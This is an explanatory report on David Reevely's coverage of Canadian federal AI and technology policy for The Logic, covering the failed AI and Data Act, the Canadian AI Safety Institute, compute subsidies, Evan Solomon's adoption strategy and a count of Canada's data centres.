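# David Reevely's reporting on Canadian federal AI and technology policy

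## Who David Reevely is and how he covers Ottawa

David Reevely is a Canadian journalist in Ottawa who covers the federal government for The Logic, a subscription news site about business and technology. Much of his reporting is about what happens when ministers and officials try to regulate technology, pay for it or get their own staff to use it. Artificial intelligence is a recurring subject in that work, though it is a small part of what he writes.

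Reevely came to the subject from local news. He was a reporter and columnist at the daily Ottawa Citizen, where his focus moved among city affairs, the Ontario government and the federal government's place in the capital. Jordan Timm worked with him there and later became managing editor of The Logic. In a note to staff published by The Logic (2021), Timm called him the anchor of the Citizen's city hall coverage and praised his knowledge of the city's finances. When Reevely turned to provincial politics, he covered it from Ottawa, 400 kilometres from Ontario's legislature in Toronto. Hiring announcements usually praise the new hire, so Timm's note is weak evidence of Reevely's skill, but Reevely did get years of practice covering budgets and bureaucracies before AI became a federal concern.

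He went from the Citizen to The Canadian Press, the national wire service, as news editor and then Ottawa bureau chief. In both jobs he supervised coverage of every aspect of the federal government. He started at The Logic as an Ottawa correspondent on 21 June 2021.

### The Logic and who covers what

David Skok, a former news executive at the Toronto Star and the Boston Globe, founded The Logic in 2018 with three employees and C$300,000. In *CEO interview*, for the British trade site Press Gazette, Turvill (2022) reported that The Logic cost C$300 a year and planned to publish one or two original stories a day, with a briefing every afternoon. Skok said he set reporters no quotas. He said The Logic covered Canada's shift from a resource economy to a knowledge economy, and he did not mind if people found its stories "wonkish."

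By June 2024, The Logic had 21 permanent staff and bureaus in Vancouver, Calgary, Toronto, Ottawa and Montreal, according to Reevely's report on his employer's fundraising, *The Logic announces $4M capital raise, led by FT Ventures* (2024). He reported that FT Ventures, an affiliate of the Financial Times, was leading the $4-million round of equity and debt, and that Roynat Capital, a subsidiary of Scotiabank, was providing the debt. He disclosed that The Logic covers both Roynat and Scotiabank, and an editor's note said the newsroom had produced the story without the involvement of Skok, other executives or investors. The Logic's promotional material lists the Government of Canada, Amazon and Shopify among its readers, so some of the institutions Reevely covers are also part of his audience.

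Timm hired Reevely to work with Murad Hemmadi on how the federal government shapes what The Logic calls the innovation economy. The Logic's *About Us* now describes Hemmadi as a former Ottawa correspondent who covers artificial intelligence, semiconductors, quantum computing and other deep technologies. Reevely is still an Ottawa correspondent, as is Laura Osman. Joanna Smith covers trade, and Catherine McIntyre covers venture capital and startups.

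AI policy stories cross these boundaries. McIntyre reported in November 2026 that Tenstorrent, a chip company, was lobbying Ottawa for data-centre funding, and also covered MPs' questioning of Patrick Pichette about his ties to Cohere, the Toronto AI company. Hemmadi had written about Cohere's push into Ottawa a year earlier. Meghan Potkins, the Alberta correspondent, covers that province's rules for data centres. Someone who followed only Reevely would therefore learn a good deal about departments and budgets but miss much of what the companies were doing to influence them.

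### A beat much wider than AI

David Reevely covers many subjects besides AI. His author page at The Logic lists ten pieces from 26 to 29 October 2026. Their subjects include national security policy, nuclear reactors, business taxes, fighter planes, wireless towers, resource revenue for First Nations, an Arctic port, anti-drone missiles and the upcoming federal budget. One headline mentions AI, in a story about a camera company's fundraising.

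That week was typical enough. The Logic lists another ten pieces between 23 September and 5 October, and The Logic ten more between 27 April and 5 May. Across all thirty, the camera company is the only explicit mention of AI in a headline, and one other headline concerns a data centre. Headlines undercount, of course, since a story about a budget or a drone may have plenty of AI in it. A selection from the year gives a better idea of where the subject comes up:

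| Date in 2026 | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | The 500 Calgary tech jobs that Rogers promised as part of its Shaw deal | News story |
| 1 May | EarthDaily's satellites for photographing all the world's land every day | News story |
| 5 May | A Utah county's approval of a Kevin O'Leary data centre | Briefing |
| 25 September | The RCMP's fleet of more than 1,000 Chinese-made drones | Briefing |
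| 5 October | The radio-jammer ban that pushes military drone makers to test in Texas | News story |
| 16 October | A federal plan for a 60-megawatt, defence-oriented data centre in Ottawa | Briefing |
| 29 October | Solink's US$100 million for AI-driven surveillance cameras | Briefing |
| 20 November | The heavy water that new Candu reactors need and Canada no longer makes | News story |
| 20 November | A $17-million navy contract for a drone minehunter | Exclusive |

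The data centre of 16 October combines AI, energy and defence, which Reevely had previously covered separately. Data centres house *compute*, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Compute needs electricity, in this case 60 megawatts, so the project is also an energy story, and the building has a military purpose.

His sources also reappear in later stories. For *Canada finalizing new artificial intelligence strategy for defence* (2023), Reevely interviewed Eliot Pence, a Canadian investor who had worked for the American drone and sensor company Anduril. Pence complained that Canada had AI researchers and startups but its military was "asleep at the wheel." Three years later, Pence's photograph ran with the minehunter exclusive.

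### The forms he writes in

Most of Reevely's pieces are short. Of those thirty, 23 were briefings, which each cover a single development and feed the afternoon round-up. A briefing comes with a "talking point" that puts the development in context. Briefings let one correspondent keep up with a whole government, and Reevely had three on 29 October. That pace leaves little time for interviews, so a briefing is best read as a dated record that something happened.

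News stories give Reevely room to compare an official plan with other evidence, as in *Feds will work with private sector on new government-wide AI tool* (2025). A "Talking Points" box under the headline condenses the story into two bullets for people who will read no further. Reevely started from a promise in the federal budget and emailed questions to the Prime Minister's Office and the agency in charge. He then added what two senior officials had said on stage at an industry conference the month before, and closed with a procurement watchdog's warning about unreliable government data. Most of the story's critical force comes from the way Reevely put these sources together, since none of them had set out to comment on the others.

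Reevely covers meetings in a looser format. In May 2024, the minister Anita Anand gathered academics and think-tankers to advise on AI in government. *Wanted* (2024) reports the day under one-word labels such as "Trust," "Talent" and "Privacy," with a few sentences from the participants beneath each. The format is quick to read and records who said what, but it does little to test what they said.

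Reevely writes long features for The Logic, which calls them Big Reads. *Once unstoppable, government digital service reform hits a wall in Canada* (2024) follows two small units, one federal and one in Ontario, that tried to modernize how governments serve people online. Reevely interviewed founders and former staff, went back to the British and American offices that inspired the units, and used an official evaluation from 2021. Some of the people he spoke to still worked in government, and The Logic withheld some of their names to protect their jobs. Reevely reported that the Ontario minister did not acknowledge his inquiries and that the federal minister refused an interview.

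The length is useful because it leaves room for small cases. Ontario's unit noticed that doctors kept retyping long drug names into a government form, and proposed an autocomplete feature. A former senior official told Reevely that the health ministry at first resisted because it thought the site was none of the unit's business. No press release would contain that story, and a reporter filing three briefings a day would be unlikely to find it. Its weakness is that the official is unnamed, so readers have to rely on Reevely's judgment of the source. The piece also carries a correction about one interviewee's role in an earlier project.

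Two other labels help show whose view a sentence expresses. The Logic files some pieces as analysis, including Reevely's account of the April 2026 fiscal update, whose headline describes Prime Minister Mark Carney as "buying time." Other pieces belong to newsroom projects, such as the 2023 defence story, which was the eleventh of thirteen parts in a series on Canada's position in AI. Even in ordinary news stories, Reevely writes some judgments in his own voice. Pence's "asleep at the wheel" is a source's opinion, but in the defence story Reevely himself writes, without attribution, that Canada's military "badly lags" its allies in adopting AI. He then supports the general complaint about slow purchasing with a list of delays that readers can check, including 25 years to buy helicopters.

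### How much of the work is public

The Logic has a hard paywall, according to Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor and longtime subscriber, who writes that nearly all its articles are open only to people who pay. Subscribers can send individual articles to others as gifts. Anyone can see the headlines, dates and bylines on Reevely's author page, sometimes with a line of summary. For many briefings, nothing else is public. From these listings, a reader can tell that Reevely covered an event and when, but not whom he spoke to. The headlines may not be his, since editors write them in most newsrooms.

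Shared bylines also make it hard to tell which reporting is Reevely's. Seven reporters signed the October 2026 budget preview, with no indication of who wrote which part. *Sovereignty, data, control* (McIntyre, Brownell and colleagues, 2025), a round-up of The Logic's annual conference, lists six reporters, with Reevely third, and doesn't indicate who wrote which part either. It quotes AI Minister Evan Solomon's view that getting companies and governments comfortable with AI matters as much as AI sovereignty. Reevely also wrote his own story on that remark, and it is the only one of the two pieces that can safely be attributed to him.

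Government documents partly make up for this, because they can be used to check his reporting. In May 2024 Reevely wrote that Ottawa wanted a plan for its own use of AI within a year. The government released the plan more than two months ahead of that target. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first-ever Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the federal public service* (2025) is dated 4 March.

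### Who controls what in Ottawa

That secretariat is one of several federal bodies that appear repeatedly in Reevely's AI stories, and their powers are easy to confuse. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet. With its secretariat, it sets the rules for spending, staff and technology in every federal department. The minister who chairs it is called the president. Anand held the post at the time of the 2024 roundtable, Ginette Petitpas Taylor when the strategy came out, and Shafqat Ali by November 2025, when the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) quoted him on public trust. The officials under the president often provide continuity through these changes.

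The most prominent of them is the chief information officer, the senior official responsible for digital policy across the federal government. Dominic Rochon held the job when Reevely quoted him in 2025. Hemmadi interviewed an earlier holder, Alex Benay, for The Logic's *Disrupting Ottawa* in 2019, as Benay left for a company that makes AI auditing tools. Stephen Burt, the chief data officer, also appears regularly, and The Logic credits him with helping to lead the work on the 2025 strategy.

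Shared Services Canada buys information technology for the federal government. Its president, Jones (2026), told MPs in *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates* that it also modernizes and operates the government's core IT infrastructure. In Shared Services Canada's *Ministerial Transition 2025* (2025), officials told their incoming minister that few people know the agency, though it is among the largest single buyers of information technology in North America. So a Treasury Board rule may determine whether a public servant can use a certain kind of AI tool, while Shared Services often decides which tool is available. That is why the agency has the lead role in the government-wide AI system that Carney's Liberals promised in 2025.

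Solomon, the minister of AI and digital innovation, focuses on the economy. He is responsible for the national AI strategy and for promoting *adoption*, meaning the use of AI tools by businesses, public services and individuals, rather than their development. He also speaks for the government on *sovereign AI*, which means infrastructure and systems under a country's own control, although people disagree about what counts as control. He doesn't write the rules for AI use inside the public service. When the government used an AI platform to sort more than 11,000 public comments on the strategy, Global News reported Solomon's assurance that the work complied with the Treasury Board's requirements.

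Solomon's top official, Mark Schaan, spent most of his career at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which Reevely tends to call by its old name, Industry Canada. The department makes industrial policy and was mainly responsible for federal AI policy before Solomon's post existed. Its minister sponsored Bill C-27, a June 2022 bill that combined new privacy law with an AI law. The bill died in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, which formally ends a session and kills government bills that have not passed.

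## The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act and federal AI safety policy

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the AI part of Bill C-27, which spent two and a half years in Parliament. Reevely covered Ottawa for The Logic throughout that time, but he seems to have left the subject to Hemmadi. A search for stories by Reevely on C-27, AIDA or the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) found none, and the substantial stories that turned up were Hemmadi's. There may be a briefing by Reevely behind the paywall. In November 2025, he wrote a few sentences on how the government's attitude to AI had changed, which are hard to judge without knowing what the law would have done.

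### What AIDA would have required

François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, introduced the bill on 16 June 2022. *The Dawn of AI Law*, by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, told business clients that Canada seemed ready to move from policy frameworks to "hard law."

KYE Protocol's *AIDA*, a compliance checklist, lists the act's main duties in order. A bank that used AI to decide who gets a mortgage, for example, would first have had to assess whether its system was "high-impact." If it was, the bank would have had to reduce the risk of harm or biased results and monitor whether its precautions worked. It would also have had to keep records, publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister of any serious harm.

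The bank could not have completed the first step, because the bill left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, according to *Digital rights advocates say Ottawa’s AI law still needs work* (Hemmadi, 2023). Until the government wrote those regulations, no company could have told from the act whether the other duties applied to it.

The bill defined harm more clearly, as damage to an individual's physical or psychological well-being or economic interests. Companies that broke the rules would have faced fines of up to $10 million or three per cent of global revenue. A new AI and data commissioner would have enforced the law from inside the innovation department, which was also responsible for promoting Canada's AI industry.

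### The critics and Champagne's reply

Second reading, when MPs debate a bill's principles, began on 4 November 2022. Hemmadi (2022) reported that day in *Champagne calls for Parliament to move forward with privacy legislation* that AIDA was already contentious. Industry groups and privacy experts agreed that Canada had to replace its old privacy law, even if some disliked Champagne's version. Because the government had put AIDA and the new privacy law in one bill, disputes over AIDA held up the privacy law, which had broader support.

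One complaint about AIDA came from Ana Brandusescu, an AI governance researcher at McGill University, who told Hemmadi that there had been "zero public consultation" before the bill appeared. *AI Oversight, Accountability and Protecting Human Rights*, by Malik, Solomun and colleagues, also listed consultation among its concerns. Champagne answered in 2022 that "we consulted widely." A year later he told the House of Commons industry committee that officials had held more than 300 meetings on the bill with business leaders, academics and civil society. Those meetings may have improved the amendments, but they took place after he had introduced the bill, so they are not evidence against Brandusescu's complaint.

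Other critics objected to what the bill left out. Christelle Tessono, who had studied the bill as a fellow at Princeton University, pointed out that an AI tool can affect a whole community even if no one can show how it hurt a particular person. A law about harm to individuals would miss such cases. Blair Attard-Frost, a doctoral researcher at the University of Toronto, said the bill ignored workers who might lose their jobs. Sam Andrey, who runs the Dais, a Toronto think tank, raised possible damage to democracy and the environment.

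AIDA also excluded federal institutions and ministers' offices, and the Canadian Bar Association's privacy section warned that this could make it harder and more expensive to challenge a department's AI decisions in court. But according to National Magazine's *Making AI legislation work for Canadians*, the section also wanted Ottawa to treat foreign companies as compliant if they followed substantially similar rules at home.

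Almost everyone disliked the bill's vagueness, for different reasons. Executives said that regulations that had not yet been written created uncertainty and could stifle innovation. Geist (2023) thought the bill left nearly all the real work to a process that would take years, and suggested that Parliament start over.

Champagne's main defence was that AI might already be affecting who could get insurance or a loan. He told reporters in 2022 that ensuring its responsible use was "the right thing to do, full stop." This was a good argument for having an AI law, which most of his critics also wanted. His better reply, in 2023, was to promise amendments specifying which systems the act covered, including tools used by police, employers, health-care providers and the courts. The amendments would have dealt with much of the uncertainty, but Teresa Scassa, a University of Ottawa law professor and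 member of the government's AI advisory council, still thought they would leave the law's structure unchanged.

Tessono also objected that a commissioner who answered to the innovation minister was "not independent." A senior official, whom Hemmadi did not name, replied that the commissioners of competition and patents have similar ties to the department, and that the government wanted the enforcer close to its policy work.

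MPs approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023, according to The Hill Times's page on the policy researcher Isaac Gazendam, and then sent it to the industry committee. Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* (2025) reports that the committee was still reviewing it clause by clause when prorogation ended the work on 6 January 2025. AIDA therefore lapsed with its amendments unsettled, without Parliament having rejected it.

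Ottawa's voluntary code of conduct for generative AI survived. Launched in September 2023, it had provisions similar to AIDA's but no penalties. By June 2026 it had 46 signatories, including Cohere and IBM, according to *Solomon says new laws will address Canada’s AI trust deficit* (Osman, 2026).

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

CAISI did not depend on the bill. The April 2024 budget set aside $50 million for the institute and far more for compute, and Champagne launched the institute that November. Hemmadi (2024) described its three parts in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*. The innovation department houses the institute. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which also runs the national AI strategy, received $27 million to fund outside researchers and help AI institutes in Edmonton, Toronto and Montreal hire safety scientists. The National Research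 Council works on the government's own priorities, such as cybersecurity.

CAISI's mandate includes testing AI models. When the institute launched, officials had not decided which risks to test for or whether to ask for models before their release. Britain's institute had trouble getting models even after eight major developers agreed in 2023 to let it check them before release.

Views on the institute's priorities also differed somewhat. Melika Carroll of Cohere wanted it to focus on "real-world risk," meaning the privacy, security and bias problems that customers ask about. *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* (da Mota and Cass-Beggs, 2024) welcomed the institute but questioned whether it would prioritize the gravest dangers of the next generation of AI. Elissa Strome, who runs the national strategy at CIFAR, said the research would start with problems such as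 bias and disinformation but "can't ignore" threats to human existence.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and one of the best-known people warning about advanced AI, called in late 2023 for a Canadian AI safety institute and a licensing regime for advanced models, according to The Logic's *Bengio backs creation of Canadian AI safety institute*. The federal government created the institute but did not introduce licensing.

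The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) is still operating in late 2026, though its work carries no enforcement powers. That work includes joint tests with other countries and advice for developers and the public. It studies risks ranging from AI-enabled fraud to systems that hinder human oversight. In July 2026 it published guidance on what evaluators should disclose about their tests.

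On 13 October, Canada and the United Kingdom renewed the partnership between their institutes. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), the two governments have promised regular exchanges on what the most advanced models can do and how to evaluate them, but will only explore running tests together.

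The $150-million investment in Bengio's work on safer AI is three times CAISI's original budget. In September, AI Minister Evan Solomon pointed to the investment as proof of Canada's leadership, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says* (2026).

### Reevely on the turn from risk to benefit

A year earlier, Solomon had seemed to be moving in the other direction. On 3 November 2025, he spoke at The Logic's annual conference in Toronto, mostly about getting more people to use AI. Reevely (2025) reported in *AI adoption is just as important as AI sovereignty, Solomon says* that Solomon had said the Liberals under Justin Trudeau dwelt too much on AI's dangers and not enough on its potential. Champagne had been the face of much of that government's AI work and had said that Canada would lead by developing AI responsibly. Reevely added that this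 attitude was consistent with warnings from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Canadian AI pioneer, that AI could wipe out humanity.

The passage is useful because Reevely put Solomon's criticism next to the record of Champagne, the minister Solomon was criticizing. Champagne was finance minister by then, so Solomon was faulting a cabinet colleague's work. Reevely mentioned Champagne's current job but didn't comment on the awkwardness.

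The criticism appears only in paraphrase, with no date or occasion, so it is hard to tell how forcefully Solomon made it. He seems to have thought the risks were real, since in the same story he acknowledged "genuine concerns about AI running out of control" and about lost jobs.

Reevely's comparison with Bengio and Hinton is only partly right. Bengio did advise the government, and he supported CAISI. But AIDA mostly addressed more ordinary harms, such as biased loan decisions. Reevely mentioned neither AIDA nor CAISI, and someone who read only his four sentences might think the Trudeau government had written its AI policy mainly to prevent human extinction.

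Champagne and Solomon also had more in common than the passage suggests. When Champagne launched CAISI in 2024, he said that people needed to feel AI was safe, and that this trust would encourage adoption, which would raise productivity. A year later, Solomon told the conference that widespread use would depend on widespread trust. He broke more clearly with Champagne on legislation, promising not to bring AIDA back.

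The government's emphasis has since shifted again. Solomon gathered ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September 2026 to discuss AI safety, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations. In November, Canada signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*). Still, Reevely's passage now reads as a description of the government's position in late 2025 rather than its current direction.

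### The bills that followed

The Carney government has proposed several narrower laws instead of one general AI law. Osman counted four by June 2026. One would ban deepfakes in elections, and another would make it a crime to share sexualized deepfakes of people without their consent. The other two, C-34 and C-36, are broader, and the government introduced both within two weeks of its new AI strategy (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*).

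Bill C-34 is mainly about social media, but it also covers major AI chatbots. According to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work* (2026), the bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly," lower the risk of harmful content, and have a plan for conversations that involve suicide, self-harm or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step and said its effectiveness would depend on the details.

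Chatbots had become an urgent matter that winter, when Solomon summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa. Geist (2026) warned at the time against simply extending the government's earlier online-harms plan to chatbots. Private conversations differ from public posts, and he argued that such a law would undo privacy safeguards and revive proposals to monitor users and report them to police.

C-34 is now before the Commons heritage committee, which had one day of public testimony left in early December and will turn to amendments in the new year. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) points out that the Liberal majority lets the responsible minister, Marc Miller, decide which amendments pass.

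Solomon's own bill, C-36, would replace the private-sector privacy law that C-27 had also tried to replace. Osman (2026) reported in *Canadians could demand firms delete their personal data under new privacy bill* that companies would have to disclose when they use AI for important decisions and what information led to the result. The bank with the mortgage system would therefore have to explain its AI decisions to customers. AIDA would also have required it to look for and reduce bias. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a University of Ottawa law professor, told Osman that the government still hadn't explained how it would regulate AI tools themselves.

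A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce both bills, with fines under C-36 of up to $25 million or five per cent of global revenue. OpenMedia's *Fix Bill C-36* (2026), a campaign page, objects that the commission would report to Solomon, whose job includes attracting AI investment. Tessono had raised a similar objection to AIDA's commissioner. The existing privacy commissioner, who is independent of ministers, would keep responsibility only for the public sector, where the Privacy Act governs how departments handle personal data.

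Officials expected the commission to take about 18 months to set up. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites Geist's estimate that C-36 will take effect only around 2030. A third bill, C-22, which would require companies to retain metadata that police might want, is further along. Geist's *Doubling Down on Metadata* (2026) reports that a Senate committee sent it back to the full chamber with 11 amendments in November.

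Osman, not Reevely, wrote The Logic's main stories on C-34 and C-36 that June. None of 30 Reevely headlines from April, September and October 2026 is about either bill, though he may have written about them in June, when Solomon tabled C-36. The item closest to AI safety in The Logic's listings is an 8 April briefing on Anthropic's announcement that its latest model had found thousands of security holes in common software.

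## Federal AI spending and Evan Solomon's push for adoption

In April 2024, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced $2.4 billion for AI, including $2 billion for compute and only $5.1 million for the commissioner's office that would have enforced AIDA.

In the same announcement, the prime minister promised $200 million, through regional development agencies, for AI startups and for AI adoption in fields such as farming and health care. The announcement also included $100 million for a National Research Council program that helps small and medium-sized businesses build and use AI, and $50 million to retrain workers whose jobs AI might disrupt, the same amount as for CAISI. The money for adoption and workers came to less than a fifth of the money for compute.

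The argument for spending on compute was that Canada had very little of it. *Federal budget to pump $2B into AI compute* (Hemmadi, 2024) cited a study by the Dais that measured the processing speed of computers under public or academic control. Canada had 41 petaflops, Britain 82 and the United States almost 3,726. These figures exclude the capacity that companies rent from cloud providers, so they support spending on public supercomputers more than subsidies to business.

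The government planned to spend its AI money more slowly than the announcement suggested, leaving $1.6 billion to the last two years of a five-year plan, 2027–28 and 2028–29, as Hemmadi (2024) reported on budget day in *Federal budget pushes businesses, pension funds to bet on innovating at home*. Reevely's budget story that day was about the deficit and a tax increase on capital gains, judging by its headline. He wrote about the AI money at another time, under the headline "Feds must get $2.4B in AI funding out to businesses quickly: Anand." Anita Anand's call for speed was reasonable. The regional agencies' AI programs opened in October 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Federal government launches programs to help small and medium sized enterprises* (2024), but firms had to wait until March 2025 for help with their compute bills.

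### How the compute money works

The Government of Canada's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* divides the $2 billion among three programs. Up to $700 million is for companies and consortiums that build or expand commercial AI data centres in Canada. Up to $1 billion is for public infrastructure, mainly a Canadian-owned supercomputer for researchers and some companies. Shared Services Canada and the National Research Council will also run a smaller, secure facility, partly for national security research.

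Data centres and supercomputers take years to build. The third program, the AI Compute Access Fund, helps small and medium-sized firms rent capacity that already exists. The Government of Canada (2025) launched it with $300 million.

American companies owned most of the computing capacity startups used, so most of a quick subsidy would go to them. Canadian chip firms wanted a "buy Canadian" rule to prevent this. Hemmadi (2024) reported in *AI startups clamour for access to Canada's $2B compute plan* that AI startups objected. Colin McKay of Waabi, a self-driving truck company, said that only foreign cloud services had enough capacity. Reliant AI, a Montreal company that expected compute to take up about a quarter of its spending in 2025, warned that switching to unfamiliar chips would itself be a cost.

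Long Dinh, chief financial officer of the customer-service AI company Ada, disagreed with both sides and thought the government should use the $2 billion to buy AI tools from Canadian firms. He thought Canadian model developers would struggle to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic however much Ottawa spent. "We need adoption more than R&D at this point," he told Hemmadi. Ada builds on other companies' models, so it had more to gain from selling to the government than from a compute subsidy. David Katz, whose firm Radical Ventures invests in AI developers, had the opposite interest and insisted that companies couldn't innovate without affordable chips.

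At first the government mostly sided with the startups. The fund covered 67 per cent of eligible costs, even when the provider was a foreign company's Canadian subsidiary, as long as the computers and data were in Canada. On 26 November 2026, Solomon announced new rates for the fund, which had grown to $1 billion. McIntyre (2026) reported in *Ottawa just gave its clearest definition yet of sovereign AI* that the fund would now pay up to 80 per cent if the provider was Canadian-owned and -controlled, made its decisions in Canada and kept its data there. The maximum for foreign companies' Canadian subsidiaries fell to 50 per cent.

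Suppose a startup has a compute bill of $1 million, all of it eligible, and receives the maximum rate:

| Provider | Startup pays under the 2025 rules | Startup pays under the November 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned and -controlled | $330,000 | $200,000 |
| Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company | $330,000 | $500,000 |

The gap would let Canadian providers charge much more. If the foreign subsidiary charges $1 million, a Canadian provider could charge $2.5 million for the same work and the startup would still pay only $500,000. Ottawa's share would rise from $500,000 to $2 million. This is an extreme case that ignores any limit on the size of a grant, but it shows that Ottawa would bear most of the cost if Canadian compute turned out to be expensive.

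The argument for paying more is that Canadian providers need customers before they can grow. Katz had similarly suggested in 2024 that developers who used Canadian data centres should get larger payouts. Vass Bednar, who runs the Canadian Shield Institute think tank, welcomed the new definition and wants public money to stop flowing to foreign firms. But the criteria McIntyre lists are about who owns and runs the provider, so a Canadian provider could still spend much of the subsidy on American chips.

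The fund's slow start came before it had any ownership rules, so the rules can't have caused it. By June 2026 the fund had awarded $66 million to 44 companies, an average of about $1.5 million each, even though more firms had applied than it could support.

### Adoption against sovereignty

A year before the new rules, Solomon had argued that owning the technology wasn't all that mattered. In his story on Solomon's appearance at The Logic's conference in November 2025, Reevely reported that the minister wanted people to use AI in health, defence, government and agriculture. One of Solomon's examples was software that takes notes and books appointments so that doctors can see more patients.

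Solomon said he didn't want Canada to be "a farm team for the U.S." or anyone else, meaning a place that develops talent for richer clubs. It is a little unclear whether he ranked AI adoption above sovereignty or level with it. According to Reevely's headline, adoption was "just as important", but in the story Reevely paraphrased Solomon as considering it more important for Canadians to start using AI tools. The Logic's round-up of the conference also described Solomon as treating the two as equal, so that is the safer reading.

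The two aims can conflict. A clinic that starts using an American chatbot increases both Canada's adoption rate and its dependence on American companies. Natasha Tusikov of York University and Blayne Haggart of Brock University wrote in Policy Options that month that American technology firms were beholden to the Trump administration and couldn't be relied on to uphold Canadian law. They thought Ottawa was so eager to promote AI that it was neglecting its job as a regulator.

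Tusikov and Haggart also objected to how Solomon was making the strategy. In September 2025 he had named a task force of 28 people and given them a month to make recommendations on research, adoption, commercialization and public trust. Reevely's only comment on the deadline was the word "just." Tusikov and Haggart wrote that a 30-day sprint couldn't produce sound ideas in the public interest.

Solomon also told the conference that the government would use AI to process some of the more than 11,000 public comments. Reevely presented this as a sign of how strongly the government wanted to overcome officials' caution about the technology. The approach was quick but risky for a minister who had tied adoption to trust. In a Leger poll cited by Policy Options, 64 per cent of respondents said they might trust AI with simple household tasks, but only 36 per cent said the same of health advice.

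### What "AI for All" delivered

Solomon had said the strategy would probably appear early in 2026, but Carney launched it on 4 June as "AI for All." The Logic's main account was *Canada’s new AI strategy sets lofty goals for adoption and growth* (Hemmadi and Osman, 2026).

The strategy matched what Solomon had said about adoption at the conference. The government aimed to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, and added $500 million to the $200-million regional program from the 2024 package. It also counted a $500-million program at the Business Development Bank of Canada, a federal lender, that pairs smaller firms with advisers and finances their AI projects. The Liberals left out a rebate they had promised in the 2025 election, which would have covered 20 per cent of what a small or medium-sized business spent on adopting AI.

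The target depends heavily on what counts as adoption. A day before the launch, the same bank published a survey in which 30 per cent of small and medium-sized firms already used generative AI. That is more than double the government's starting figure for businesses generally, so the two figures presumably measure different things. For example, an employee who occasionally drafts an email with a chatbot could count under one definition but not the other.

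The government also forecast that the strategy would add almost $200 billion to the economy and create 250,000 jobs by 2031. Hemmadi and Osman report no estimate of jobs lost, although Solomon had called job displacement a genuine concern. The strategy promised training for workers and six industry tables where employers, unions and governments could discuss skills.

The strategy was least specific about trust. The government proposed free AI lessons, watermarks on AI-generated content and a certificate for trustworthy products, but it wasn't clear how officials would enforce some of these measures. Arvind Gupta, a University of Toronto computer scientist who had served on Solomon's task force, liked the direction but said, "I'd like to see the details." In October, Carney appointed a 13-member council to advise on carrying out the strategy and on AI safety (Hemmadi, 2026, *Carney picks big-name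 researchers and investors for new AI advisory council*). Its members include Yoshua Bengio.

The strategy addressed the "farm team" problem with money for Canadian companies. It included a new $500-million fund that could take ownership stakes in them, whereas Ottawa had usually offered grants or something like loans. It also included an extra $700 million for the Compute Access Fund.

### Counting the data centres

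The strategy also committed Ottawa to backing data centres of at least 100 megawatts, mostly by promising to buy some of their processing power. Two months earlier, The Logic had tried to find out how many data centres Canada had and how many of the planned ones were real. In *We found every data centre in Canada*, Hemmadi, Reevely and colleagues (2026) counted 309, using public and private databases, regulatory filings and company announcements. The text doesn't separate operating centres from planned ones in that total. Ontario had the most, with 112. Many of the country's data centres were older buildings for storing data or connecting telecom networks, and were of little use for training AI.

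Reevely wrote the article's section on Alberta, where the gap between proposals and projects was widest. By September 2025, the agency that runs the province's power grid had 33 proposals that would use about 20.7 gigawatts in total. It considered 15 of them viable and approved three, for 1.2 gigawatts, or about six per cent of the power developers had asked for.

Reevely also checked individual claims. The largest project on the grid agency's list would have used 1.9 gigawatts, as much as Alberta's biggest power plant produces. The chief administrator of Ponoka County told him it was planned for neighbouring Clearwater County, but Clearwater's economic development officer had never heard of it. The Logic found nothing about the project beyond one line in a spreadsheet, and left it and other sketchy applications out of its analysis. This is some of Reevely's most useful AI reporting, because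 politicians tend to quote the total of all proposals as if they would all be built.

The article also helps readers judge the federal plans. In October 2025, the innovation department estimated that an AI data centre costs $19.5 million to $33.5 million per megawatt, mostly for equipment. At those prices, the $700 million for commercial data centres in the 2024 package would pay for between 21 and 36 megawatts. The 60-megawatt defence centre that Reevely reported on in a briefing for The Logic in October 2026 would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion if the government filled it with AI equipment.

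Ottawa therefore needs private investors. In his part of the article, Hemmadi explained that large data centres generally get financing only when they have a customer with a strong credit rating, which few technology companies have. The federal government has one, so its promise to buy compute could help data centres get financing. By June it had received 160 proposals, and the deals it was working on could add 850 megawatts by 2030.

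Electricity could still hold those projects back. Hemmadi concluded that cheap, reliable power mattered more than the cold climate Trudeau's government had promoted as an advantage. Provincial policies largely determine who gets that power. British Columbia was making data centres compete for 400 megawatts over two years, and Quebec's utility wanted to double its rates for large ones.

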